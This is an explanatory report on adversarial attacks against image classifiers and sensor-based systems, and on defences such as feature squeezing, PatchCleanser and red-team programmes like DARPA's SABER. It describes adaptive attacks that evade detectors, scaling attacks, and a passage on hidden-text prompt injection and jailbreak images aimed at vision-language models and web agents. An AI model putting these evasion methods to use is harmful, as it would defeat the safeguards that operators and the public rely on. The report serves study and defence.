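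The forgeries imitated real anatomy and convinced doctors, so the model's failure was different from one caused by an image built to confuse a classifier. A more accurate model might have been misled just as easily. In a separate test, the team had a hospital's permission to intercept and alter scans as they crossed the hospital's network. If the scanner had signed each scan, the receiving system could have detected the changes by checking the signature.

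## Can a system detect images designed to make its model err?

People can still recognise what an adversarial example shows, but a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, gets it wrong. The altered CT scans, by contrast, also deceived doctors. If a smuggler prints an adversarial patch on a boat's roof, the patrol drone's camera records the roof correctly, so the checks on the sensor and the file all pass.

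### How a small change alters the answer

For an image x with the correct class y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and ε is the largest change allowed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists three common ways to measure the change: the number of altered pixels (L₀), the straight-line distance between the images (L₂), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). Many studies use L∞ with ε = 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change few people would notice.

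Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose a simple classifier scales each value to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and adds the results to get a score for "warship". Random noise of 8/255 mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, moves the score by 4.7. Neural networks are more complicated, but anyone with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each value, take a small step in that direction and repeat.

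A patch attack has a different limit. The attacker can change the pixels in one region as much as they like but cannot touch the rest:

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ p

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, p is the attacker's pattern, and r is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker wants, which makes it suitable for printing. However, a pattern that works on a computer may fail outdoors.

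An attacker without a copy of the network can build the image using a similar network, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model also fools another.

### Looking for signs of manipulation

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image. One way to simplify an image is to reduce its 256 brightness levels to 8, which are about 36 steps apart. Values of 100 and 108 then both become 109, so a change of eight steps often disappears. The detector raises an alarm if

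‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁ > T

where F gives the probability of each class, s(x) is the simplified image and T is the threshold. The left side adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the model rates a picture as 90% warship and 10% fishing boat, but the simplified picture as 20% and 80%, the total is 1.4. A genuine picture might go from 95% and 5% to 92% and 8%, a total of 0.06. Simplifying can also erase real detail, so small or distant boats may cause false alarms.

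Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the network. Some that Carlini and Wagner examined use principal component analysis to find the main ways genuine images differ from one another, then flag images that differ in other ways. A patch has to influence the whole prediction from a small area, so it often produces very strong activity there. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector that searches for such areas by applying a series of thresholds to the network's activity.

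A system can also check whether the model's answer fits its surroundings and stays the same over time. If the drone's model labels a boat a warship in one frame and a fishing boat in the next, something may be wrong, because a pattern designed for one viewing angle can stop working when the drone moves. An answer that doesn't fit the scene, such as a lorry on open water, is another warning sign, but it may be correct if the lorry is on the deck of a ferry.

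The operator of an online model can sometimes detect an attack from the history of requests. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to submit thousands of slightly different images to find one that works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) compared a new detector that looks for such series with an earlier one, Blacklight. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, two standard attacks beat Blacklight in 35% and 55% of attempts, after an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. Neither attack ever beat the new detector. An attack designed to evade this type of detector succeeded, but only by adding a lot of visible noise. The method can't detect an attacker who develops the image on a private copy of the model and submits it once.

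### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their creators believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, adds a class called "adversarial" and trains the network to put manipulated images into it. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack directly on the retrained network and succeeded every time, with the average change to the image, measured by L₂, rising only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the detector did poorly even when the attacker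 was unaware of it, rejecting 40% of genuine images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

The attack works because a detector's score is one more number that the attacker can calculate and push down. A version in *USAD* (2026), simplified here to a single image, chooses the change ζ that maximises

L(f(x + ζ), y) − S(x + ζ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is large when the classifier is wrong, and S is large when the detector rates the image as suspicious. An attacker can use the same approach against feature squeezing by looking for an image that the model misclassifies both before and after simplification. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks using small changes succeeded against feature squeezing and against combinations of detectors. Combinations of several weak detectors were only slightly harder to evade than the individual detectors.

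After these failures, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got round all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all had passed such tests.

One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the scores for each class change. Roth and colleagues reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Existing attacks were easy to catch because their images either were only just inside the wrong class, so a little noise changed the answer, or had abnormally high scores. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted the attack image until its scores matched those of a genuine image from another class, and the detector caught 17% of these. When they also made the scores stable under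 noise, it caught none, though it did reject some genuine images by mistake.

Another of the defences made its model easier to attack. It changed how the network's units respond so that attackers could no longer calculate how to alter an image to cause an error. The defence was combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels. Adversarial training is the approach that has best withstood later attacks, and the combined model's reported accuracy under attack was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how to alter the images by averaging over thousands of random changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

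Their attacks used well-known tools, but they had to design each one for a specific defence, and they conclude that this work cannot be automated. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying many attacks and counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the model scores 50% accuracy on each test, but an attacker who can choose between the two attacks can fool it on every image.

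Recent work follows this advice more often. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detector with attacks that aim to fool the classifier and the detector together, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls for attacking every detector directly. The adaptive attack in *SpaNN* was not designed to beat two rival patch detectors, Jedi and Themis, but it reduced their detection rates far below what their own papers had reported for adaptive attackers. SpaNN itself did better. Making a patch less conspicuous reduced its effect on the model faster than it reduced SpaNN's ability to find it, and a detector is still useful if attackers can evade it only by weakening the attack.

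### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing that an image is suspicious is closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than it seems.

The proof starts with a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε for a genuine image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

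1. The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label, which is correct because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
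4. The search may find some other image x′ first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. If the detector accepts x′, its label must be correct.

The classifier therefore gives the right answer for every change up to ε/2. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The search in step 2 would be far too slow for a real neural network, so the construction is useful mainly for checking claims. Anyone who reports a very robust detector is also reporting a very robust, though slow, classifier, which readers can compare with the best classifiers known.

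Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The table shows four of the 14, all tested on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Size of change, ε | Accuracy claimed for the detector at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | 2.9 (L₂) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
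| Ma and Liu (2019) | 4/255 (L∞) | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

The last row is the detector that checks images by adding noise. Its claim was modest enough to pass this test, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The comparison can identify implausibly strong claims, but a claim that passes may still be false.

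The theorem rules out detection as an easy way round the problem, unless slow computation turns out to make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it will, because training data, not computing power, seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not show that robust detectors are impossible. People recognise objects despite small changes to a picture, so robust classification must be possible.

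The theorem also does not rule out detectors that work only against attackers who don't know about them. And it does not cover patches, because Step 4 adds two distances together, which fails if "distance" means the size of a single patch. If one copy of a picture has a patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, each copy is one patch away from the original, but no single patch turns one copy into the other.

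### Covering the patch

Because a patch is confined to one area, a defender can build a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a stated kind and size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the image with masks. A mask that hides the whole patch removes the attacker's influence on the prediction. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the method tries masks all over the image, chosen so that at least one must cover the patch completely. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

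Suppose a picture of a fishing boat is ten columns wide and a patch can cover any two neighbouring columns. With masks placed three columns apart, each mask has to be 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 columns wide. Mask A covers columns 1 to 4, mask B covers 4 to 7 and mask C covers 7 to 10. The attacker places a patch on columns 9 and 10 that makes the model classify the picture as "warship". PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. Masks A and B leave the patch visible, so the model's output is "warship" both times. Mask C hides the patch, and the output is "fishing boat".

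A majority vote would give the wrong answer, so PatchCleanser keeps the mask that disagreed with the majority and adds each mask in turn as a second one. The table shows the answers for all the combinations (applying the same mask twice has the same effect as applying it once).

| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | warship | warship | fishing boat |
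| B | warship | warship | fishing boat |
| C | fishing boat | fishing boat | fishing boat |

Once mask C hides the patch, adding a second mask doesn't change the answer, so every answer in that row is "fishing boat" and PatchCleanser returns it. The attacker could design the patch so that mask B produced a third answer, such as "buoy". PatchCleanser would test that answer too and discard it, because masks B and C together give "fishing boat". A wrong answer can never fill a whole row, because every row includes mask C.

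This reasoning holds only if the model recognises the unaltered boat under every pair of masks. If it does, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer, wherever the attacker puts it and however much the attacker knows. Xiang and colleagues checked this condition on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for a square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, about as many as an undefended model. The condition held for 62.1% of images, and this is the certified accuracy, the share of test images that no such patch can make PatchCleanser misclassify. Earlier certified defences classified only about 55% of unaltered images correctly.

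The guarantee depends on the patch size that the defender assumes. If a patch on a boat's roof covers 2% of the frame, it will cover 8% once the drone has halved its distance to the boat, unless the system crops the picture to the boat. PatchCleanser can also handle several patches or other shapes, but it then needs more masks and certifies fewer images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with more than one label.

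Certified accuracy can also fall sharply when classes differ only in a small detail. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with 36 masks, which make 666 combinations. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of test images with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs met the condition for certification. Training the networks on signs partly hidden by the same masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. Against actual patches, the larger network's accuracy was 76.6% with no defence, 74.6% with PatchCleanser and ordinary training, and 85.7% with PatchCleanser and the new training. These patches were digital, and the attack did not target the defence.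 A drone that tells fishing boats apart by their registration numbers would have a similar problem with masks.

### Certifying an image during an attack

Xiang and colleagues' certificate applies to test images whose correct labels are known, but a drone has no label for the boat in front of it. It could instead use the model's own answer and require every masked version to produce the same answer. However, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the original image would have earned the certificate and a patch changes the model's answer, the patched image can never earn it, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but without a certificate the drone has no guarantee that the label is right.

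Their own method, MRCert, applies up to four masks at once, which lets it recover and certify the original label of some patched images. In a test with a real attack on 500 ImageNet pictures, it returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% of the pictures that the unprotected model got wrong when the patches were 16 pixels wide in 224-pixel images. With 32-pixel patches, the share was 24.8%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these pictures at either patch size.

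The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size and that the model would have classified the clean image correctly. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That may be fast enough for a drone selecting a boat to follow, but it is too slow for automatic braking in a car.

### Images aimed at vision-language models

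A vision-language model uses an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. Developers often reuse openly available encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore develop an image on a public encoder and use it against any system that shares that encoder. The paper's attack, which makes only small changes to a picture, performed strongly against several open models.

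Companies keep the encoders of their commercial models private, but attacks developed on other encoders can still work against those models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) developed images on several open encoders and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Its method was more effective than earlier methods against all three models. One earlier method had succeeded in 45.7% of attempts against GPT-4o. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

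Transfer also depends on what the attacker wants. An image that makes a model misdescribe a scene only has to shift the encoder's output, whereas a jailbreak image has to make the language model ignore its safety rules. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that jailbreak images have generally failed to transfer between open vision-language models, although text jailbreaks do transfer.

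Most defences for these models try to make the answer correct instead of detecting the attack. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, divides them into retraining the model, adjusting it while it is in use, and changing the image or its encoded form. Adjusting the model during use slows it down. Retraining is expensive, may not help against new attacks, and can damage ordinary performance. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that two light forms of adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 45 and 50 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but genuine photographs. Its own model, adversarially trained from the start on much more varied data, performed about as well as ordinary models on unaltered images.

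### Images that change when scaled down

All of these checks depend on the detector and the model receiving the same image. Often they don't, because a model usually needs a much smaller picture than the camera or website supplies, so software shrinks it before the model receives it.

Suppose a program reduces an image of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 10 by 10. The model then sees only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels can decide everything the model sees, while a person looking at the full picture sees the original scene with some faint speckle. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) is an early account of this attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) states its two requirements, where S is the harmless picture, Δ is the change and T is the picture the attacker wants the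 model to see:

S + Δ ≈ S, and scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person looking at the full-size picture sees a sheep, but the model is given a smaller version that is an ordinary picture of a wolf, and classifies it correctly. Feature squeezing on the small picture does not reveal the attack, because the answer is "wolf" before and after simplification. A person or another program checking the full-size picture finds nothing suspicious either. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attack works whatever model comes afterwards, so a more robust classifier would not help.

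The attacker needs to control individual pixels, which is possible in an image file but hardly so in a scene that a drone films with its own camera. The risk is therefore greatest for unsigned pictures from outside sources.

A system can detect the attack by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. A genuine picture will be blurred but still show the same thing, while a manipulated one will show something different, such as a wolf instead of a sheep. The system can also prevent most such attacks with area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. In the example above, changing one pixel in a hundred from black to white would raise the average by less than 3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker would have to alter most of the picture, and people would notice.

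The problem has returned with vision-language models, which can read text in a picture and may follow it as an instruction. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes generated images whose hidden text could not be recovered at 512 by 512 pixels but became readable after heavy shrinking. Across 300 test cases, the attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average against four commercial models, compared with 41.08% for the best earlier method. In a separate test on web-browsing agents, the models noticed the hidden instructions more often, but only about 4% of the attacks changed what the agents did.

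The system should shrink the picture once and give the same copy to the detector, the model and any human reviewer. It should also give all of them the same cropped or compressed version and the same video frames. If the model examines one frame in thirty, a detector that examines different frames can miss the attack.

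## Which deceptions pass the checks, and how hard are they to carry out?

A good decoy fools both a model and a person looking at the same picture, whereas an adversarial patch fools only the model. If a smuggler moors an inflatable decoy boat in the harbour, it passes the patrol drone's authentication, signal tests, image forensics and patch detectors, because none of them tests whether an object is what it looks like.

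### Decoys, camouflage and projections

Decoys can be far cheaper than the weapons they attract. *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Washington Post, 2022) describes wooden copies of American rocket launchers that looked real through Russian drone cameras. According to a senior Ukrainian official, the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks.

To expose a decoy, the drone needs to check a feature that the builder did not copy. A thermal camera can show whether an engine has been running recently. Suppose half the boats in a harbour are decoys, 60% of the real boats are warm from recent use, and 10% of the decoys contain a heater. A warm boat then has an 86% chance of being real, and a cold one has a 31% chance. If the opponent puts heaters in half of the decoys, the chances become 55% for a warm boat and 44% for a cold one, so the thermal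 camera hardly helps.

Radar exposes a plastic hull because plastic reflects much less than steel, but a strong echo is easy to fake. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) note that a metal corner reflector one foot wide can appear to a radar as large as 500 square metres. A detailed radar image is harder to imitate, because the opponent has to reproduce the pattern of bright and dark spots as well as the total strength of the echo.

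Movement is harder to fake. A boat under way leaves a wake and slows in turns, so the opponent has to tow the decoy or give it an engine. Activity over days or weeks also helps distinguish real boats from decoys, because crews load, refuel and move real boats. Imitating that takes people and fuel every day. But some real boats stay moored and cold for weeks, so a lack of activity is only weak evidence of a decoy. The opponent also only has to imitate what the drone's sensors can detect, and can leave out the heater if the drone has no thermal camera.

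Camouflage, by contrast, is meant to prevent detection. If the drone uses its radar only to confirm boats the camera has found, it will never check a boat hidden from the camera by a painted net. To find such a boat, the radar has to search the whole area independently of the camera.

Decoys can also exhaust the people who review a system's detections. If each object takes two minutes to review, 60 decoys take two hours. The RAND team notes that an opponent could keep deploying decoys until the army has to ignore the AI system.

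A projected picture is easier to expose than a solid decoy. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected pedestrians and road signs, and driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye reacted as if they were real. A projection adds no solid shape for lidar or radar to detect. For cars that rely on cameras alone, the team built a detector from four small neural networks that analyze an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. It caught 99.4% of the projections in their test with no false alarms. To fool lidar as well, an attacker can stand a cardboard figure in the road, which requires no electronics.

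### Genuine records that are out of date

A picture can be genuine, unaltered and correctly dated, and still show a scene that no longer exists. A boat travelling at 10 metres a second can be 6 kilometres from its recorded position after ten minutes. The use of a building can also change. If 2% of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the database, almost 10% of the entries will be wrong after five years. Even a new satellite picture may not reveal the error, because a warehouse that has become a clinic can look the same from above.

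According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab. But the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose software helped American forces strike targets in the Iran war, says there is no evidence that it was at fault.

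An outdated record requires no effort from an opponent, because the defender supplies it. To catch outdated records, a database has to store the date when someone last confirmed each fact. The entry date is not enough, because copying an old record into a new database gives it a recent entry date. An opponent can also exploit the time between observations by moving a launcher as soon as a satellite has passed.

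### Correctly signed falsehoods

An attacker who controls a sensor or holds its key can give false data a valid signature. Sometimes the device itself allows this, as when a Nikon camera signed pictures it had not taken. An attacker may also extract the key from a captured drone, replace the component that feeds data to the signing chip, or obtain the key from an insider.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, warns that traditional threats often outweigh the new ones specific to AI. It lists insiders, compromised suppliers and attacks on the root of trust, the component that all other security checks rely on, among the traditional threats.

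A tamper-resistant chip makes a drone's key hard to extract, but anyone who holds the drone can still put a false scene in front of its camera. If each drone has its own key, an attacker who captures a drone can imitate only that one.

Cancelling a stolen key takes time. Suppose the operator notices the loss after three days, cancels the key a day later, and updates the other drones once a week. Those drones could accept forged messages for up to 11 days, though the messages may still conflict with other evidence. The stolen key might be used in two places at once, or a camera with a different key might show empty water at the reported position.

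In a report, the National Academies recommend authenticating every part of an AI system, including its sensors, and state that this largely deals with attacks on deployed systems. That is too optimistic if the attacker has a valid key. Authentication also does not protect against decoys, and the National Academies acknowledge in the same report that camouflage and deception remain possible even with strong cyber defences.

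### From a false reading to a collision

A false reading that passes a check may still do no harm. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and traced the effects of sensor attacks through the rest of a vehicle's software. To cause harm, an error usually has to survive fusion with data from other sensors, then tracking and planning.

Sensor fusion may prevent the initial error. If an attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. But researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against systems with sensor fusion, so the published tests do not show whether the other 55 would fail against such systems. FusionRipper and the altered traffic cone show that fusion can also fail.

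Errors that get through sensor fusion are often too imprecise or too brief to affect how the vehicle drives. Weather, lighting and sensor noise change the effect of an attack, and the attacker rarely knows the vehicle's exact equipment. Tracking software tolerates occasional missed detections, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to hide it in many consecutive frames. In one experiment on software that predicts how other vehicles will move, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

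A false obstacle has to appear close to a car's path to make the car brake hard, but sensors record nearby objects in more detail, which makes them harder to fake. Some errors are dangerous only in particular situations. The result of misreading a stop sign, for example, depends on whether other traffic is crossing.

Researchers often test attacks on a connected detector, tracker and predictor rather than on a complete vehicle. Real software has additional safeguards, some of them accidental. For example, one prediction attack targets a neural network that Apollo uses only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may also make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving, so an attack meant to make a parked car seem about to pull out might have no effect.

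Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed this using recorded driving data. When they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the software stopped predicting its path. In another test, delaying the lidar data by one second made the system miss a vehicle ten metres ahead. The team altered the data directly, so these tests do not show that an attacker could cause the same errors on a road.

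A similar failure has happened without any attacker. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The RAND study, drawing on the official investigation, reports that the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the history of her movement, which the software needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

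The review covers vehicles whose software consists of separate modules. It excludes designs in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, where errors may spread differently.

### What happened when RAND tried to hide a Jeep

The RAND study examined whether an opponent could realistically hide a valuable target from a military AI system. The first experiment measured how much the attacker needs to know. The team trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, then attacked it by making small changes to every pixel. The classifier was 73% accurate without an attack.

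| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact model, including all its parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The exact figures would differ for a larger model, and an attacker in the field usually cannot alter every pixel.

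In a second, more realistic experiment, the team attached printed adversarial patches to a Jeep, drove it through a desert landscape and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed the patches with complete knowledge of three detectors. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they interfered with detection only while the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. The team estimates that hiding a target from distant surveillance aircraft could require a patch the size of a football field.

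They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still let the system detect a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second. This assumes that the patch fails independently in each frame. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

For radar, simulated corner reflectors on vehicles lowered the detector's score from 57% to 32%. The score combines how well the detector finds vehicles and how well it identifies them. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they might draw attention to the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

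Simple methods sometimes worked better than adversarial ones. In a test on recorded speech, adversarial noise lowered a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered accuracy to 32%. The team concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

That conclusion does not cover decoys, which the team left for future work, or attackers who have broken into the system's network. It also applies better to high-flying aircraft than to the patrol drone, because the drone might descend to 20 metres to read a boat's name, and the patches on the Jeep worked at that height.

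### Opponents with time and access

RAND's conclusion is less reassuring if, as David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum, opponents have the time and means to prepare. An army that holds a harbour for months can watch how drones approach, try different patterns on its boats and keep those that seem to work. If it shoots down a drone, it may recover a copy of the model. These advantages weaken RAND's argument that attackers know too little, but not its argument about distance, because the army cannot choose the height from which the next drone will film.

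The National Academies take a position between these two. They consider attacks that need unrestricted access to the model unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but note that attacks can transfer from more accessible models and that changing the surroundings requires no access at all. RAND's first experiment supports the point about transfer, since an attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design still reduced accuracy to 18%.

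More realistic tests would help settle the disagreement. The *White paper* (2026), on how civilian research could serve defence, argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. Laboratory tests of single attacks are also limited. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the US military's research agency DARPA, explains that researchers in most demonstrations fully controlled the data and had access to the model, so the results may not carry over to military operations.

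### What SABER is testing

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme is assembling a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test military vehicles in realistic conditions. On the programme's web page, DARPA says the security risks of AI on the battlefield are "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

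SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-stage plan. The red team prepares for four months, spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle, then turns to drones, and finally documents what it has learned. The ground vehicle has to cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down, and the drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission.

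These tests address several weaknesses of earlier research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team must consider effects on several sensors and will work with different levels of knowledge about the target. The team must also get each attack into place, for instance by hacking a sensor or putting a patch in the vehicle's surroundings.

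The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights θ set the importance of each factor and add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 5 metres a second to 2, P is 0.4. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.3, then R is 2.5 with equal weights.

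The goal for the fourth experiment is to raise R by 40% over the first. But R can rise without more damage. In the example, halving the preparation time raises R to about 3.2, even though the vehicle moves no slower. Readers would need to see the speeds and mission results separately to judge how dangerous the attacks are.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. Kitware, an American software company, has a $4 million contract to develop attacks that work in the physical world. If the 24-month programme began around the time of the BAE report, the drone exercises would run until about the end of 2027.

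DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER by early December 2026. Participants need its approval to publish, and much of the work is secret, so detailed results may never become public. The programme looks only for weaknesses and does not develop defences, so even published results might not show how much each input check helps.

### Attackers ranked by their means

The table starts with the attackers who need the least equipment, access and skill. The order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared them directly. Attackers with more of these are not always more successful, since a person with a can of paint can defeat some checks that a skilled codebreaker cannot.

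| Attacker's means | Checks this attacker would defeat | Evidence the attacker would still have to fake or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, nets and decoys | Authentication, signal tests, image provenance and forensics | Heat, detailed radar images, movement, change over time |
| One ordinary radio transmitter | Format checks on AIS and ADS-B messages, basic checks in satellite receivers | Authentication with a trusted clock, direction of arrival, inertial sensors |
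| A similar AI model and a printer | Detectors designed without an adaptive attacker in mind | Certified defences within their stated limits, other kinds of sensor, views from farther away |
| Equipment that tracks the target and reacts in real time | Authentication of message contents, tests for sudden jumps, some lidar fingerprints | Direction of arrival, accurate inertial sensors, sensors outside the equipment's reach |
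| A captured copy of the system, including its model and alarm thresholds | Most learned detectors, and residual tests if the attacker can introduce a slow drift | Certified defences within their stated limits, measurements that the attacker cannot influence |
| A working key or control of a sensor | Authentication, image provenance, and checks inside the compromised sensor | Sources with separate keys, until the operator cancels the stolen key |
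| A state that controls the area and combines several of these methods | Many comparisons between sources, as well as the checks above | Sources beyond its control, such as an earlier survey or another country's satellite |

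## What should a system do when a check fails or cannot decide?

A check can pass an input, reject it or reach no result, for example because a picture has no signature or a second source is out of range. The best response depends on how likely the input is to be false and how much harm would come from accepting a false input or rejecting a genuine one.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is false, and a check has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are false, and the check catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 genuine inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

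99/(99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The alarm is still informative, because before it the chance that the input was false was only 1 in 10,000. Further evidence is easier to add if the chance is written as odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the alarm multiplies them by 99, giving 1 to 101. A second alarm from an independent check with the same rates multiplies them by 99 again, making them about even.

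| When the system raises an alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alarms | 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Either of two checks alarms | 99.99% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Both checks alarm | 98.01% | 0.01% | 49.5% |

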